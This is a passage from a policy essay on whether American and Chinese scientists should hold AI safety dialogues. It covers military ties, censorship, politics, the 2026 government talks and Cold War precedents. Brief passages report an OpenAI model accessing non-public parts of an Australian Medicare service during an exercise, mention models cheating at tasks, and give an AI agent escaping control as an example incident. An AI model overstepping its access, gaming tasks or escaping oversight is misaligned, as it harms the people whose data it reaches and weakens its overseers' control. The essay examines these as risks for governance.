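The review is good evidence that civilian and military researchers work together in China, but some of its details are unreliable. Three of the footnotes cite the wrong papers. Cheung describes another paper as an attempt to hide a model's origin, but its title is about planting backdoors in models that several parties train jointly. Most of the surveillance work involved Chinese models rather than American ones.

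Evidence that the PLA uses a company's model doesn't show that the company helped. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) reported that a Chinese defense contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with an intelligence tool based on DeepSeek. The contractor had a commercial incentive to exaggerate. Even if the claim is true, the contractor would not have needed DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the model's weights.

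This risk is serious for some institutions and slight for others. Cheung mentions Nanjing University of Science and Technology, one of seven universities with especially close ties to the defense industry. An organizer would need a very good reason to invite its weapons researchers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is harder to judge because it has more than a hundred institutes, one of which employs Zeng Yi. A rule against inviting anyone whose employer also does military work would exclude Zeng and probably most of Tsinghua. If China applied the same rule in return, it would exclude many Americans. Anthropic, for instance, was the first AI company to put its models on classified US networks, according to La Nación.

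It makes more sense to ask what a particular group does and how it could use what is discussed at the meeting. Even safety research can be hard to judge this way. A classifier that recognizes requests for nerve agents works much like one that recognizes criticism of the Party. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers distilled Claude to build a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media.

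### Lending respectability to censorship

Because *anquan* has such a broad meaning, a foreign scientist who praises Chinese work on AI safety may seem to be praising censorship as well. If a dialogue ended with a joint call for developers to assess the *anquan* of every model before release, the American signatories would have bioweapons in mind, but Chinese regulators could cite it to justify the tests they already run for politically sensitive text.

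Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule. If that is right, a meeting that gives Chinese institutions a larger role in writing the rules could do harm even if no one there learns any secrets.

It is hard to find evidence that meetings of scientists have made Chinese censorship more respectable, and the Chinese government began censoring AI models without foreign approval. The risk of lending censorship respectability looks real at a public event with ministers on the stage and very small at a closed workshop on why models cheat at their tasks. Participants can reduce it by naming the specific hazard in both languages, because a statement about, for example, models that help terrorists make nerve agents is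 of little use for justifying censorship.

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes nearly the same complaint about the United States. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai warns that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of talent.

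### Bargaining for chips, or slowing a rival

Chris McGuire, who handled US policy toward China on AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, has made the most thorough case for expecting little from talks. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, argues that Beijing worries far more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. By his account, China was about eight months behind and believed it could catch up, so it would refuse any limit that made catching up harder and would treat safety talks as a way to get technology.

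McGuire's main evidence is the 2024 meeting between the American and Chinese governments in Geneva. The United States sent technical experts to explain which risks the countries shared, and China sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chip exports. McGuire also points to arms control. Leading PLA strategists have described it as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Washington and Moscow made no substantive progress in nuclear talks until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them both, and Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. McGuire concludes that nobody could verify an AI safety agreement with China and that China probably would not keep one.

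McGuire still supports a dialogue with China, but only on safety. He accepts that neither country wants terrorists to design a biological weapon with AI, and that dealing with such risks will eventually take cooperation. He would keep export controls off the agenda while the United States tightens them until its lead grows to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Beijing would then fear American models more and have a stronger reason to negotiate. After the September summit, McGuire said that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, according to VOA. He added that talks could help both governments understand the risks.

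Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side in Geneva because Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate. That would explain why China sent diplomats, without implying bad faith. But that motive would not have made the meeting more productive, since the American experts still had nobody to discuss the details with.

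McGuire's argument is much stronger against a negotiated limit on AI development than against a meeting of scientists. A Chinese participant at a workshop on evaluation could complain about export controls, but nobody there could relax them, so the complaint would do little harm.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the United States and ...", and called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he also has a commercial interest in those restrictions. Yet he thinks that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that AI companies should first admit outside evaluators, and that companies in democracies should coordinate with each other. He puts coordination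 with authoritarian governments last and stresses that their compliance will be hard to verify. Verification is partly an engineering problem, so someone who shares Amodei's fears could still want American and Chinese engineers to work on it.

Members of Congress disagree about whether to hold talks with China on AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and said a channel on AI would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Another Democrat, Andy Kim, and a Republican, James Lankford, were open to talks. All three were discussing talks between governments, but Blumenthal's objection would apply at least as well to joint research, where people share working methods and code.

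Many Chinese commentators think the Americans are the ones with a hidden purpose. Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. According to Asia Times, others said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. George Chen, a partner at an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that China sees American "zero sum" thinking as the main problem (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). McGuire's plan to triple the American lead gives some support to that view.

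American secrecy feeds these suspicions. Chinese officials have argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are wrong to control their strongest models so tightly, because China needs them to find security flaws in its own critical infrastructure. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank that many Western analysts link to China's main intelligence ministry, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI is advancing and why its risks are a global issue. Chinese fears about Mythos have a basis. According to La Nación, former US officials told the New York Times that American officials hoped to use the model to get into sensitive Chinese networks while China was still short of chips. Still, a tool that finds vulnerabilities would let China attack other countries' networks as well as defend its own, so Anthropic's refusal to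 share it is understandable.

Cai Cuihong writes that China would exchange methods for evaluating models, reports of safety incidents and results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But it would not agree to be "folded passively" into risk-assessment or technology-review systems that the United States alone had designed. Cai also wants the agenda to stay on high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and wants developing countries to have a part in global governance. Cai's center at Fudan University (2026) nonetheless described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising.

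McGuire and Cai both want a narrow agenda, but they disagree about China's position in negotiations. McGuire wants China to be so weak that it has little leverage, while Cai says that China will cooperate only as an equal. McGuire's strategy might produce a larger American lead but no agreement if Cai is right about Beijing, and if McGuire is right, treating China as an equal would lead to cordial meetings without an agreement. Researchers can compare test results without settling this dispute, provided that both sides contribute results and neither only evaluates the other.

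### Trouble at home

People who attend may also face consequences in their own country. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see a meeting between American and Chinese participants as improper dealings with an adversary, which could hurt the participants' careers or credibility. Officials may also think they are trying to conduct foreign policy without permission. Either reaction would weaken the people who care most about safety.

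On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion of AI's dangers at the US Capitol, which Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined online. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Zeng argued that existing AI systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the systems understand. Xue called international efforts to govern AI fragmented, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Neither Zeng nor Xue revealed anything a rival could use. Tegmark criticized the United States most sharply, comparing its rules for AI unfavorably with its rules for sandwiches.

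Criticism of the event began before anyone had spoken. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, and complained that Sanders wanted to give China a "seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, respected Sanders' concerns about AI but objected to discussing them with foreign adversaries, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*. Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen also criticized the event. Greenfield, in *China is Infiltrating the Anti-AI Movement*, criticized the Western participants as well, and treated the guest list as proof that Sanders' hostility to AI was not his own.

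Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet Xi Jinping, leading American scientists could meet Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). About two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to set up a dialogue on AI. Bessent described the planned talks as one of the summit's three most important achievements.

The critics were right that Xue and Zeng advise the Chinese government, and an audience ought to know that. But the event is a poor guide to how Washington would treat an ordinary technical meeting. It was livestreamed from the Capitol a month after Sanders had proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers, and much of the anger was about the moratorium. A closed workshop on evaluation would probably attract far less attention. However, a senator can shrug off such criticism more easily than a young researcher who hopes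 to work for the government, and the political mood has not become much friendlier since. In September, Trump called the push to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

Chinese researchers also take a risk. When a state newspaper describes calls for a slowdown as a plot to contain China, a scientist in Beijing who supports a slowdown may look like an accomplice. Such a scientist also has fewer ways to respond than Sanders did.

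### Whom to invite, and whether to meet at all

Military links are a reason to choose guests carefully. A PLA engineering university has far stronger links than Concordia AI, and an organizer who finds a worrying connection can invite someone else. Researchers' freedom to speak also varies, though less than their military links do. An engineer presenting test results can speak more freely than a government adviser answering foreigners' questions about the leadership. An organizer should cancel a dialogue for either reason only if nobody suitable can come.

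Choosing participants carefully does not control where information goes, because China's intelligence law applies to everyone in the country, including the most independent researchers. If a discussion requires material that participants would want to keep from the PLA, it should not include anyone from China. Researchers from China can still join discussions of published research, which the PLA can already read.

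A dialogue could lend respectability to censorship, be used as leverage between governments or provoke a backlash, but these risks depend more on the kind of event than on who attends. They are good reasons to be wary of a televised summit that ends in a grand declaration, but much weaker reasons to refuse a small meeting about how to test models. The exception is when a government makes its scientists' attendance depend on a concession over chips, in which case the organizers should meet without those scientists.

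## Can technical cooperation be kept separate from policy cooperation?

The case for meeting despite these risks depends on scientists being able to compare ways of testing AI models while their governments argue about chips, censorship and military power. Skeptics doubt they can. If questions about testing are really political, scientists at a technical workshop are negotiating without authorization.

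### What counts as technical

Bucknall and colleagues define technical cooperation as joint work on technical AI safety, including methods for governing AI. Exchanging lessons about regulation falls outside the definition. The definition depends on the kind of work people do, so building a device for data-center inspectors is technical even though the device's purpose is to enforce a rule.

Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish coordination from collaboration. Parties coordinate when they agree on a view or a goal and then each pursue it independently. They collaborate when they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement on AI in Seoul in 2024, because the statement set up no joint project. The US and British institutes collaborated when they tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. Bucknall and colleagues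 acknowledge that other scholars use the words differently.

Both coordination and joint work can concern either technical matters or policy. Two laboratories that separately run the same test are coordinating on technical work, and the ministers in Seoul were coordinating on policy. Coordination requires much less of rivals than joint work does, because neither has to give the other access to its models or machines.

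Many activities are partly technical and partly political. The table lists five, starting with the most technical.

| Activity | What specialists can settle | What governments have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A shared benchmark (a common set of test tasks and a way of scoring them) | Whether the tasks measure the ability they are supposed to measure | Which abilities matter enough to test |
| A glossary | Whether two terms refer to the same thing | Which term goes into official documents |
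| A definition of an AI incident | What a model did, and how | Which events a country has to report, and to whom |
| A red line (something no model may do or be able to do) | Whether a particular model has crossed it | How much danger is too much |
| A treaty | How to check that the parties comply | What each side gives up, and what happens if one cheats |

Even a shared glossary can raise political disagreements. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments did not fully agree on what to call AI. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" suggests something fake, and the White House said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to say "AI", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Researchers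 have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a promise about it might cover every chatbot now on sale if the word means AI in general, or no existing system if it has the researchers' meaning.

Defining an incident is harder still. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model accessed non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorized access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental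 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American model did in China what OpenAI's did in Australia, Washington would probably have to report it under Triolo's standard but not under Chan's. Engineers can reconstruct what the model did, but they cannot choose the standard for their governments, because that choice determines how often each government has to admit its companies' failures to a rival.

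Red lines also involve both technical and policy questions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to agree on red lines for AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, because he considers a total ban unrealistic. Specialists could measure how often a model raises a false alarm about incoming missiles, but only governments can decide what rate they would accept.

### Can people who disagree about politics agree about a test?

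The best argument for separating technical from policy cooperation is that many disputes about tests have answers that don't depend on anyone's view of human rights or chip exports. Suppose a model does very well on a set of chemistry questions, and researchers then discover that the questions were in its training data. The model may only have remembered the answers, so an American who considers the Chinese government tyrannical and a Chinese scientist who considers export controls an act of aggression would both distrust the score.

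Some Chinese experts want to proceed on this basis. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and proposes technical exchanges on evaluation, talks on terminology, and "joint or parallel" exercises to rehearse responses to an AI emergency, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, a joint exercise would be collaboration and parallel ones would be coordination.

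Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can take some of the politics out of AI safety because they are more comfortable than politicians with uncertainty and scrutiny. It cites the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, to which scientists from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, contributed. This is a good example, but the contributors could agree on the evidence partly because the report did not push a single definition of AI safety.

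*America and China Can Make AI Safer* compares the two countries to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers while meeting the same safety standards. This comparison is less persuasive because the United States and Europe are allies, and everybody agrees on what counts as a plane crash.

Skeptics can reply that politics enters when researchers choose what to test. A laboratory with money for one project could study whether models help people build biological weapons, discriminate against job applicants, or leak personal data, and it can't determine by experiment which of these matters most. Chatham House finds that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, while the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union start from rights and democratic values. It also warns that officials can co-opt expert findings, reframe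 them, or blame the experts for an unpopular decision.

Governments and companies can also capture the process of turning research into standards. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to stop them from favoring their own firms. Bucknall and colleagues argue that Chinese actors have used it to justify imposing certain telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, after they had largely pushed those standards through a UN agency. They add that such misuse by China is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

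The same could happen to a shared safety test. If regulators required a passing score, each government would want a test that suited its own companies. Researchers who use a test only to compare results have much less reason to cheat, even if the science is just as hard.

Choosing topics is a political decision, but that does not rule out a technical dialogue, because the two governments' concerns overlap. China's AI safety governance framework of September 2025 covers the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves beyond human control. American developers worry about the same things. Scientists who start with these subjects are relying on a political choice that both sides have already made.

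### One word for safety and security

This overlap is easy to miss in Chinese documents because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. English-speaking researchers tend to say "safety" when they mean accidents and unintended behavior, and "security" when they mean protection from attackers. Translators have to guess which a Chinese author means, and even specialists are inconsistent. Bucknall and colleagues describe a voluntary pledge by Chinese AI companies as "safety-focused", but list it in their references as the "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment".

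The translation matters most when *anquan* means what Chinese regulators call content security. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* describes this as preventing AI systems from producing politically sensitive or ideologically undesirable material. Catastrophic risk is the danger of harm on a huge scale, such as from an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Developers can use much the same methods against both, such as training a model to refuse and filtering what it writes. The Chinese and US governments would both fail a model that gave a tester useful instructions for making a nerve agent, but they would disagree about one that answered frankly when asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, which Beijing would count as a failure and Washington as a success.

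A single *anquan* score that combines political questions with questions about weapons is nearly useless to a foreign scientist, because a Chinese model could score high by avoiding politics while still giving effective help with nerve agents. If the Chinese laboratory reports the results separately, foreign scientists can compare the weapons results with their own tests and ignore the rest.

The same ambiguity affects talks between the governments. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) calls the new US-China forum an AI *anquan* dialogue and says it will set up a way to communicate about *anquan* incidents. The newspaper's example of a risk is an AI agent that has escaped control, which both governments would presumably recognize. But "*anquan* incident" could also mean a hacking attack or a flood of banned political posts. In November Xi told Trump that their countries should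 work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). American officials would have to ask Xi which risks he meant to know what he was offering.

### Geneva, 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire makes a common complaint about the talks, that American technical experts met Chinese diplomats preoccupied with chips. Singer (2026) describes the same mismatch in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, though a Chinese participant might describe the motives differently.

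The talks may still have done some good. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the newsletter *AI Safety in China* credits the Geneva dialogue with leading to this. The presidents could agree on such a principle without a shared test or even a shared definition of AI. The mismatch in Geneva prevented technical cooperation but apparently not political cooperation. The governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

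### The restart in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue between their governments. China's announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Treasury Secretary Bessent said it could begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18 weeks to begin.

The first exchange took place in New York on September 20, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names three participants, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who led the two delegations, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. None of the three is a technical expert, though technical experts may have come with the delegations. Placing AI within the trade talks was deliberate. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's summary of the talks, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), an official explained that the AI dialogue is part of the two countries'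 regular trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge. AI was the seventh of the official's ten topics, after coal, farm products and financial services.

Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel, with another meeting due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the September exchange as the first round, but according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the US administration said the inaugural talks would be in November. China's Foreign Ministry linked the dialogue to its wish for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which goes well beyond comparing tests. Trump did not want to share much, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

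In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the clearest sign that the dialogue would have technical content, but China's public summary of the plan did not include testing, as EconoTimes points out. There is no public evidence that the two delegations have yet discussed how to test a model, though they may have done so in private.

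Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Trump also said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At most the two presidents were coordinating on policy, and even that is hard to determine without a text.

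The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Neither government seems to have published an account of that round.

The lack of technical work does the most damage to the incident channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that when Bessent described the channel in November, he did not say whether it was operating yet. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after an alert. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, and that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists EconoTimes summarizes, worries that without shared criteria one country could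 mistake an accident for an attack. If a Chinese official learned from the channel that an American AI agent was loose in a hospital network, the official would need to know whether anyone was directing the agent and how to shut it out, and a trade negotiator passing on the message would not know.

The advantage of running AI talks through the trade consultations is that He and Bessent can reach their presidents, and the trade teams have held eight rounds of talks since 2025. Without such a base, an AI dialogue might have lapsed again after one meeting, as the Geneva one did. The drawback is that a quarrel over tariffs could now end the AI talks too. On November 6 the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent US trade restrictions in a call with Bessent and Greer, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026),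 and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* had recommended nearly the opposite, a narrow and stable conversation that would not depend on the rest of the relationship.

### Chips for safety

A bargain that Singer calls "chips for safety" would tie technical and political cooperation together most tightly. The United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Singer, who reports that the United States rejected such a deal in 2024, thinks it should do so again.

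Offering China chips in exchange for a promise to test its models carefully has some merit. Diplomats often trade concessions on unrelated subjects, and if McGuire is right that Beijing cares much more about catching up than about dangerous models, chips might be the only offer that gets its attention. But China would receive something easy to count, useful at once and nearly impossible to take back, in return for a promise that is hard to check and easy to abandon. It could also use the chips to train more powerful models, which would increase the danger the promise was meant to reduce.

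A deal of this kind would also damage the technical work. If the next shipment of chips depended on whether Chinese laboratories had tested their models properly, researchers there would be under pressure to report good results, and American evaluators who opposed the shipment would have a reason to find fault. Neither group could easily admit to being unsure. Chinese officials might also hold back safety measures they would have adopted anyway, so that they could trade them for chips.

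The United States made no concessions on chips in November 2026. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls further, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi still agreed with Trump about military AI, if Bessent's account is accurate. Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". This suggests that China will sometimes discuss AI risks without getting chips in return, but an unwritten principle requires very little of a government. China might be less willing if the United States asked it to delay a model or admit inspectors.

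Chips may also be a weaker bargaining tool than they were in 2024. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 processors it can buy under license because it wants to build up its own chip industry. But he had a political interest in making American policy look successful, and China might be more interested in chips better than the H200. Still, none of the Chinese experts whose views *AI Safety in China* summarized in May asked for chips in exchange for talking about safety.

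### Where the separation holds

Whether a technical discussion can stay technical depends mainly on what decisions depend on the result. Suppose Shanghai AI Lab and the British AI Security Institute ran the same hacking test on the same open-weight model and got different scores. They would probably look for a difference in their methods, such as one team giving the model better tools or more attempts. Neither side would gain much from a false answer, and each could check the other's work without seeing anything secret. But if the score determined whether the model could be sold in Britain, the same disagreement would become a trade dispute.

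Separating technical cooperation from policy cooperation works well for most questions about whether a test is valid and what a model did. It fails when someone has to decide which risks deserve attention, how much danger to accept, or what a country owes its rivals after an accident. Technical experts can still advise on these decisions, for example by telling a government that a proposed red line is impossible to measure or that an incident report would be useless without technical logs.

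Organizers should not want complete separation either, because, as Chatham House argues, what scientific exchanges can achieve depends on how their findings reach policymakers. For this reason, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* suggests inviting people who work outside government but have connections to it, such as researchers from the institutions in CnAISDA. Their ties to officials make critics suspicious, but those ties would also let them take a worrying test result to someone who could act on it.

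## Has scientific contact between rivals made dangerous technology safer before?

Even before AI, people hoped that well-connected scientists would take worrying results to someone who could act on them. American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons for decades, and more recently Chinese and foreign biologists have had to deal with a dangerous experiment. Contact seems to have helped in some of these cases, but its benefit is easiest to prove where governments had already decided to cooperate.

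### The Pugwash Conferences

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting in a manifesto two years earlier, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the gathering. It grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still continue. The organizers invited people as individuals who spoke only for themselves.

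Communist governments picked politically reliable delegates to the Pugwash conferences, briefed them beforehand and debriefed them afterwards, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). When the conference met in Moscow in 1960, the Soviet delegation argued for complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests, as the Party's guidelines required (Petrova, 2025, *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*). But a physicist whom the Soviet leadership trusted could also get a hearing in the Kremlin, while Western participants, who were freer to criticize their governments, had a harder time reaching them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength".

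Western participants were not entirely independent either. In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), the historian John Krige points out that Jerome Wiesner, the US president's science adviser, needed no briefing because Washington could rely on him to present its views. In the early 1960s, the State Department also forbade some government advisers to meet Soviet scientists separately through Pugwash.

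The best case for Pugwash's influence concerns missile defense. American scientists believed that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads, would make nuclear war more likely. If one country built a nationwide defense, its rival's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it. Defenses would also give each country a reason to attack first, because its defenses would then have to stop only the missiles its enemy had left. This reasoning was unfamiliar to many Soviet participants, whose military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

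Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, argued for Soviet missile defenses at a conference in India in 1964, according to British Pugwash (2025). Later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic to their view. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites, and later to one. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The American scientists helped bring the treaty about by sharing their arguments, and did not have to give away weapon designs.

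Scholars disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve for the treaty. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) credits them with radically changing the Soviet leadership's position. It attributes part of that change to a smaller US-Soviet study group that grew out of Pugwash, because the big conferences were too unwieldy for detailed work. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* is more cautious. It traces the same events step by step, relying heavily on Evangelista's research. There is strong evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds, but only weak evidence that they then changed Soviet policy. Soviet leaders also heard the same argument from American officials, wanted an arms agreement to improve relations, and may have decided that missile defense would never work.

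Rani thinks there is a roughly even chance that the leaders would have accepted limits whatever their scientists told them, but still counts the treaty as a big win for Track 2 diplomacy. That seems reasonable, because even about a 50% chance of having made the difference to a major arms treaty is a lot for a series of meetings to achieve.

Other claims about Pugwash's influence are weaker. British Pugwash traces the idea of sealed "black boxes" of earthquake-detecting instruments to a 1962 meeting, and says that the meeting and later discussions influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the boxes were for detecting underground tests, which the treaty did not ban. Pugwash may have helped in another way, by drawing attention to radioactive fallout. Krige notes that the State Department's history links the treaty to public alarm about fallout. According to lecture slides from ICTP,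 a physics institute in Trieste, in 1972 Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the Nonproliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He was writing to persuade the Soviet authorities to keep supporting Pugwash, which gave him a reason to overstate its influence.

Historians have mostly declined to settle the question. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, explain that the participants worked informally and that many relevant government records are still classified. They say Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Some critics have described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Anyone who cites Pugwash as proof that dialogues between scientists work is therefore claiming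 more than its historians do.

China's own brief participation in the meetings is the closest precedent for including Chinese researchers in AI safety dialogues. Krige summarizes research by Gordon Barrett, who found that the Communist Party chose delegates more for their politics than for their scientific knowledge. Barrett argues that China attended partly to hide its plans for a nuclear bomb, and stopped attending in 1964, the year it first tested one. Krige considers this account too hostile. He points out that other countries also had national strategies, and that Barrett gives no evidence that most of the other participants were fooled. There is no sign that the meetings slowed China's development of the bomb.

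Political control also affected who was absent. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote critically to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982, while the Soviet authorities were persecuting him, and the second letter never reached the meeting it was meant for. The Western organizers knowingly accepted delegates chosen by the Soviet government because those delegates could talk to it, but as a result they rarely heard from anyone like Sakharov.

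### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely because it kept nuclear weapons in allied countries and worried that someone there might use one without permission. An unauthorized Soviet launch could also kill Americans, so the Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too. The Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea publicly in a speech in December 1962, and the United States let the Soviet Union know how the basic devices worked, but did not share the designs of the warheads they protected.

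Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that whether the United States shared such technology with some countries and not others depended on how complicated the technology was. An early lock was simple enough that Soviet engineers, once they knew the idea, could design their own version without American help.

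Later locks were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep inside the weapon and tied them to its other safety features, so explaining one properly could reveal a lot about the warhead. Much of the necessary knowledge was also tacit, learned by working together and hard to write down. The receiving country takes a risk too, because foreigners who help install its locks might learn how to disable its weapons.

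Ding compares four cases. The United States shared the basic idea of locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. It considered sharing more advanced locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after its nuclear tests in 1998, but shared them with neither. After the Cold War, however, it gave Russia extensive help with the safety and security of its warheads. Ding argues that this was possible because American and Russian weapons scientists knew and trusted each other well enough to work on complex technology without exposing their most sensitive secrets. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had only begun to build such relationships in the 1990s when accusations of Chinese espionage ended their exchanges.

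The argument is persuasive about simple technology, but it is less certain that trust between scientists explains the difference between Russia and China, because the politics differed too. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and it had thousands of badly guarded warheads, which gave Washington an unusually strong reason to help. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

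It is also unclear how much the original American description of weapon locks improved anyone's safety. The Soviet Union put locks on its weapons, but it had its own reasons for wanting tight control over them, and the public record does not show how much its engineers relied on the American information. The safest conclusion is that the United States shared information about a safety technology with a rival and suffered no obvious harm from doing so.

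### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Russian weapons scientists date their partnership to 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests. In 1974 their governments had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither government had ratified it, because they could not agree on how to check the size of an explosion. In 1987 senior specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They proposed trying the rival measurement methods on real explosions.

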